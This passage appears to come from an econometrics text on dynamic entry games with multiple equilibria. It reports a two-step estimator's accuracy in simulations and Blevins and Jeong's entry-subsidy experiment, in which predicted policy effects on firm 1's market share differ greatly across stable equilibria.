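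The two-step estimator matched the correct equilibrium in 99.6% of repetitions, and its average error for the monopoly profit was only 0.02. This result depends on all 200 simulated markets being in the same equilibrium. Nothing in the model favours one firm over the other, so in real data one chain might dominate some towns and its rival others, and pooling fails in that case.

The effects of a policy can be hard to predict even when the payoffs are correct. Blevins and Jeong added an entry subsidy to 10,000 games with several equilibria. With a subsidy of 0.25, 86% of the games still had more than one equilibrium, and with a subsidy of 1, 53% did. In at least 90% of the games that still had several stable equilibria, the predicted change in how often both firms are active was the same in every stable equilibrium. But the predicted change in firm 1's share of time in the market typically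 differed between them by about 80 percentage points.
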